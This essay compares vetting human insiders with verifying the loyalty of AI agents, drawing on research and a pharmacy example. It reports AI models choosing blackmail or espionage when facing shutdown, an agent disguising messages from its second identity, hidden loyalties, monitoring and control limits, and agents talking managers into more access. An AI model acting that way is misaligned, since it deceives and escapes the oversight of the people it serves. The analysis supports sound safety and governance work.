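Governments have vetted people for decades, but few vetting officials have thought about AI agents, and few AI researchers know much about vetting. In *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer try to connect the two fields. Martin used to head the British government body that advises organisations on protective security, and Mercer researches AI at the Alan Turing Institute. They write about insiders, meaning agents who cause harm using access they were trusted with. They think most of the questions security staff ask about a human insider also make sense for an AI one.

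### Human insiders and AI insiders

Martin and Mercer begin with a widely used model of human trustworthiness that has four dimensions: benign intentions towards you, integrity in dealing with others generally, competence, and consistency in keeping promises. They think the last three carry over to AI systems reasonably well, but that benign intentions are harder to pin down. This is a problem for a verifier because benign intentions come closest to loyalty. A carer who plans to steal her patient's tablets may still be skilled, punctual and honest with everyone else.

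Their taxonomy sorts insiders by five characteristics that vary among known human cases, and adds three more. At the pharmacy it might look like this:

| Characteristic | Human carer | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Intentionality | Steals tablets, or misreads a label | Pads orders by design, or because of a tendency that arose in training |
| External influence | Acts for herself, or for a drug dealer | Acts on its own training, or on a stranger's hidden instruction |
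| Covertness | Falsifies the tablet count | Writes a misleading log |
| Timing | Took the job in order to steal, or began later | Had the fault when the patient installed it, or acquired it afterwards |
| Access | Has a key to the medicine cupboard | Can read and change all her prescriptions |
| Vulnerability | Gives in to flattery, fear or debt | Gives in to flattery or cleverly worded text |
| Physicality | Can pocket the tablets | Has to work through other machines or people |
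| Accountability | A court can punish her | Nobody has settled who should answer for it |

Most known human insiders became disloyal after they joined, as Ames did. An AI agent can also go wrong after installation, for example when well-meaning developers keep editing its standing instructions until it behaves differently.

The analogy is weakest for vetting. Martin and Mercer say that none of the usual checks on job applicants has a direct equivalent for AI systems, and offer only rough substitutes. A model card, in which a developer describes a model's purpose and test results, could serve as a CV. The training data could stand in for the people an applicant associates with, and a body such as AISI could maintain something like criminal records. They also doubt that a model has a stable personality, since its prompts shape so much of what it does. Psychologists have studied people for over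 a century, and no comparable research exists on AI systems.

### Do AI systems deceive on purpose?

Martin and Mercer claim that a language model's misleading answers don't indicate deceitful intent or scheming, because the model isn't conscious in the human sense. In their view, models are bullshitters rather than liars, since they neither know nor care whether what they say is true. They apply this view even to an experiment in which a model traded on inside information and hid its reasons from its manager.

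Later evidence makes the claim harder to defend. Anthropic's 2025 report on "agentic misalignment", reprinted in part in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), covers 16 models in simulated scenarios, including one in which an executive was about to shut the AI system down. Models from every developer in the study sometimes chose harmful acts, such as blackmail or helping with corporate espionage, when these were necessary to pursue their goals. In AISI's 2026 tests, an agent planned to delay a message from its second identity so that the message would look like independent feedback. An agent indifferent to what its readers believed would have had no reason to do this.

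The blackmail scenarios were artificial, and AISI doesn't know to what extent its agent thought its situation was fictional. None of this is evidence of consciousness. But a verifier can look for deception without knowing whether an agent is conscious, by checking whether the agent's false statements change with what its reader already knows and whether they help it towards some goal. Martin and Mercer partly concede this. Their taxonomy allows for intentions that nobody designed, and they say that covertness implies some deception, which implies some intention.

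*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) errs in the opposite direction. It describes an "agentic insider threat" that no test before deployment can detect, because it defines the agent as one that behaves well whenever anyone evaluates it. That definition is no evidence that such agents exist. The survey also says the most dangerous human insiders are sincere people who have absorbed a slightly wrong version of their employer's goals, whereas Martin and Mercer think they are the ones whom a hostile state recruits and directs. The cases of Ames and Montes support Martin and Mercer, although sincere but misguided employees would rarely appear in a list of convicted spies.

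### How the two compare

| | Human | AI agent | Easier to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to internals | Weak, indirect signals | Full access for the developer, usually none for customers | AI, for its developer |
| Repeatable tests | Few, and she remembers them | Millions, each from a fresh start | AI, unless it recognises tests |
| Copies | None | Often thousands | AI, but one mistake affects every copy |
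| Traceable past | Scattered among many witnesses | Detailed, but in one company's hands | AI for its developer, human for outsiders |
| Change after an update | Usually gradual | Sometimes complete and overnight | Human, unless the developer freezes the model |
| Something to lose | Job, freedom, reputation | Nothing obvious | Human |
| Legal liability | Direct | Falls on people or companies, if on anyone | Human, if a court can reach her |

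An AI agent's developer can examine the agent far more closely than an employer can examine a carer's mind. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, notes that developers know the system's architecture and training data, can read the reasoning it writes down, and can build deceptive agents to test safeguards. The written reasoning may not match what the model computed, but Martin and Mercer point out that people's explanations of their own decisions may be no more accurate. Customers normally have almost none of this access. Even auditors who could examine a model's internals often missed hidden aims that researchers had planted.

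A developer can also publish an agent's objective. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) describes earlier work in which considerate human experts outcompeted selfish ones by delegating their choices to a language model with a published objective. When the objective wasn't published, customers trusted AI experts less than human experts. But a published objective shows customers only what the developer asked for, and the agent may do other things. Grok, for example, looked up Musk's opinions although its instructions didn't tell it to.

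Identical copies of an AI agent share its test results and its flaws, while each carer is a separate risk. Suppose a pharmacy chain deals with 1,000 carers, each with an independent 1% chance of being disloyal, and with 1,000 copies of an AI agent whose model has a 1% chance of containing a secret loyalty. On average, each group has ten disloyal members. The chain will almost certainly have at least a few disloyal carers but fewer than 30, while there is a 99% chance that all the AI agents are loyal and a 1% chance that all are disloyal. An examiner can test one model much more thoroughly than she could check each carer, but if she misses the flaw, the chain may receive 1,000 bad orders on the same day.

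Records of a carer's past are patchy, but they are held by schools, courts and former patients who have no reason to protect her. The AI agent's history is more complete, but one company holds it, and an insider there may be able to alter it. Even the company may not know some of that history. Martin and Mercer mention that poorly paid gig workers, whose values nobody has checked, do much of the fine-tuning of models.

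An update can change an AI agent overnight, but a developer can also freeze a model and let customers confirm that it hasn't changed. Nobody can keep a human carer's circumstances fixed in this way, and a carer's loyalty may change if they get into debt.

A carer has something to lose, which makes her easier to deter but also easier to coerce. If she steals, she can be prosecuted or sued directly, unless she works from abroad under a false name, as the North Korean workers did. In that case, an AI company with an office and a bank account would be easier to sue.

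A developer can probably verify its AI agent better than an employer can verify an employee. A pharmacist who can't see an AI agent's weights or training data could probably verify a human carer better than the agent, mainly because other people know the carer and a court can punish her.

### Could one test serve both?

In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) compare giving a human psychological test to a language model with putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the robot has no pulse. Psychologists model a person's score on one item of a test as

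*Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ*

Here *ξ* is the hidden trait, *λᵢ* is how strongly it affects the score on item *i*, *αᵢ* is a baseline and *εᵢ* is noise. Two groups can share a test only if it has measurement invariance, which means that people with the same *ξ* have the same spread of scores whichever group *g* they belong to:

*F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)*

Suppose the item is a box of tablets that isn't on any list. If a carer could sell the tablets, her loyalty strongly affects whether she takes them, so *λ* is large. An AI agent has no use for tablets and would leave them alone even if it were disloyal, so its *λ* is close to zero. Passing this test is therefore evidence that the carer is loyal, but almost no evidence that the AI agent is.

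Questionnaires have the same weakness. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compared people with language models that answered personality questions using data about particular people. In one version of the experiment, 29 of 44 questions related to the underlying trait differently in the two groups. Sühr and colleagues explain that averages can also look human but be meaningless. A model that answers 4 out of 5 to everything gives 4 to both "I keep my promises" and "I break promises when it suits me". The scorer reverses the second answer to 2, so the average is an ordinary-looking 3.

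Such tests can also make an AI system look worse than it is. Voudouris and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, warn of errors in both directions and recommend learning from researchers who test animals. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) discusses the difference between performance and competence, which also matters for loyalty because an agent that can't open the attachment containing a bribe will appear to have turned it down.

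A pharmacist could do without a common scale and use one test for carers and another for AI agents, as long as researchers had checked how well each test predicted betrayal in its own group. But it is hard to find enough known betrayals to check the tests against.

### A matched test

Comparing how the two kinds of agent behave under temptation would take a more careful experiment. A matched test would have to give both:

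- the same errand, instructions, response format and tools, as *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends for comparing human and AI abilities
- an equally strong temptation, perhaps cash for the carer and, for the AI agent, a better score on something its training rewarded
- equally good reasons to think the temptation is real, and the same apparent risk of discovery
- a comparable history with the principal, because someone hired for an afternoon owes a stranger very little

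Equal temptation is the hardest of these to arrange. Researchers could offer the rewards to agents who had no principal to betray, and adjust the rewards until humans and AI agents accepted equally often. To learn which kind of agent is easier to verify, they would also need known traitors in both groups. They could plant a loyalty in some of the models and secretly pay some of the people to serve the other side, then count how many traitors in each group the examiners caught and how many loyal agents they accused.

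No study seems to include such a test. Recent loyalty benchmarks concentrate on AI agents. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) examines whether language models stay loyal to a principal while another party presses them for information or concessions, and whether they refuse the principal's own reasonable requests. A matched test should also check for such refusals, because an agent that refused everyone would otherwise look perfectly loyal.

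The closest experiment with both kinds of agent is in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025). In it, 390 people wrote instructions for an agent who would report ten die rolls, with higher reports earning more money. The agents were another 975 people and four language models. In a second version, agents reported income subject to a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. When told to cheat fully, human agents obeyed about 25% to 40% of the time and the models about 60% to 95%. In the die-roll version, the gap remained when each kind of agent received instructions written for the other.

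These results don't show that humans are more loyal, because cheating earned money for the principal. The models therefore served their principals' financial interests better than the people did. The human agents were also paid to comply, so they were tempted to obey. The experiment measures willingness to resist a dishonest principal. The pharmacist should care about that too, since a patient who wants extra tablets might find it easier to get an AI agent to lie for her than to get a carer to. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may refuse more often. The researchers could test loyalty by offering agents a bribe to report *lower* rolls than the real ones, so that their principals earned less than they were owed.

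### Agency law

Principals have always had to hire people whose loyalty they couldn't verify, and the law offers them some protection. As Kolt explains, American common law requires an agent to act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the job. The agent may not profit from the principal's transactions, help the other side, compete with the principal, or use the principal's property or secrets for anyone else. The agent must also pass on facts the principal would want to know. Because the duty is general, the principal doesn't have to list every possible form of disloyalty in advance.

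Kolt uses these rules as a guide and doesn't claim they already apply to AI agents. One suggestion is to presume that an AI agent is disloyal unless it can explain how its action served the user. If the patient's agent chose an expensive brand, it would have to justify the choice. This would expose crude favouritism, but a capable agent with a secret loyalty could probably write a convincing justification. Like the fiduciary duties proposed for brain technology, the rule depends on someone noticing when an agent breaks it.

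### Why the usual tools fit AI agents poorly

Three tools normally support an agent's legal duties, and Kolt doubts that any of them works well on AI.

Incentives align the agent's interests with the principal's. A carer may work harder for a bonus, but an AI agent doesn't necessarily care about money. A developer could make it care, but this would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to control. Kolt adds that AI agents often fail through incompetence, which a bonus wouldn't fix.

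Other researchers are more hopeful about incentives. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) treats scheming as a rational response to imperfect monitoring and proposes designing incentives that lead agents to reveal what they know. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) reviews experiments in which language models responded to contracts and to how closely others could observe them. In one, models acting as employers preferred enforceable incentive contracts to arrangements based on trust. But these models were playing games with stated payoffs, and a model may play such a game well even if the payoffs have no influence on a secret loyalty. Rewards during training do shape a model's behavior, but the developer, not the patient, controls them.

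AI agents are difficult to monitor because they act quickly and in large numbers, often on tasks the principal can't judge. Kolt thinks using other AI agents as monitors is promising but risky, since they can fail in the same ways. Monitoring also only identifies problems, and someone still has to address them.

Enforcement usually means dismissal, legal penalties or a damaged reputation. Switching off an AI agent may be expensive if a business depends on it, and by default fines and prison do not deter it. Training it to value its freedom would make prison a threat, but would also give it a reason to resist being switched off.

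### Making developers and deployers answerable

Penalties can still deter the people and companies behind an AI agent, but several of them may share responsibility for one bad order, including the developer, the company that offers the agent and the patient who uses it. Kolt warns against copying agency law too literally. A principal's liability often depends on how much she controls the agent, so a company could escape liability by controlling its AI agents less.

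Kolt would instead look at who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. If the agent has a hidden tendency to pad orders, the developer usually fits that description, since it can inspect the training data and change the model. A pharmacy chain that kept using the agent after several warnings should share the blame. The law already makes principals liable for carelessness in selecting, training or supervising an agent.

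The best argument for making companies liable for secret loyalties in the models they sell is that they have the most access to those models. Liability gives a company good reason to use that access to look for a secret loyalty before selling a model, even one that an employee planted without permission. This works best if the company is liable whether or not it was careless. If it could escape liability by showing that it took ordinary precautions, it would have less reason to search any harder.

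Users need some liability too. Köbis and colleagues found that about 95% of people reported die rolls honestly when they did it themselves. When people set a machine's goal on a dial running from accuracy to profit, only about 15% chose full accuracy. A vague goal let them profit from cheating without asking for it. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) suggests that others may also judge people more leniently for a bad outcome if they delegated to a machine instead of a person. The evidence is weak, since the effect was not statistically significant in one of the paper's analyses (*p* = 0.098).

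Liability also has gaps. The law usually covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt questions whether that limit suits agents whose behaviour is hard to predict. Holding specialised agents to a higher standard, as the law does with human specialists, could discourage large developers from building a pharmacy agent and leave the job to companies with less money for safety. A small developer may go bankrupt before it pays damages, and the threat of a lawsuit won't deter a foreign intelligence service. A patient also can't sue over an agent's slight preference for one pharmacy if she never notices it.

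### Limiting what an agent can do

A principal can also assume that the agent is disloyal and limit the damage it could do. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) for a company called RobotCorp. The case assumes that the AI is misaligned and relies on monitoring, controls and the ability to recover from harm. Researchers compared the case with British guidance on human insiders and found that the case left out ways people and AI systems could work together. For example, the AI might influence employees, make a dishonest one more skilled, or help an outsider get into the company's systems.

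If the AI agent may order only the prescribed dose and the carer may collect only a week's tablets at a time, neither can do much harm with one order, but they might do more harm together. For example, if the AI agent falsely reported a delivery missing and the carer confirmed it, the pharmacy might send a replacement.

Limits also tend to loosen. Martin and Mercer note that employees accumulate access as they change roles, and that an AI agent might persuade a manager to give it more by claiming that it can't do its job otherwise. The claim may well be true. A patient who lets her agent order early before a holiday has a good reason, but she has to remember to withdraw the permission when she gets home.
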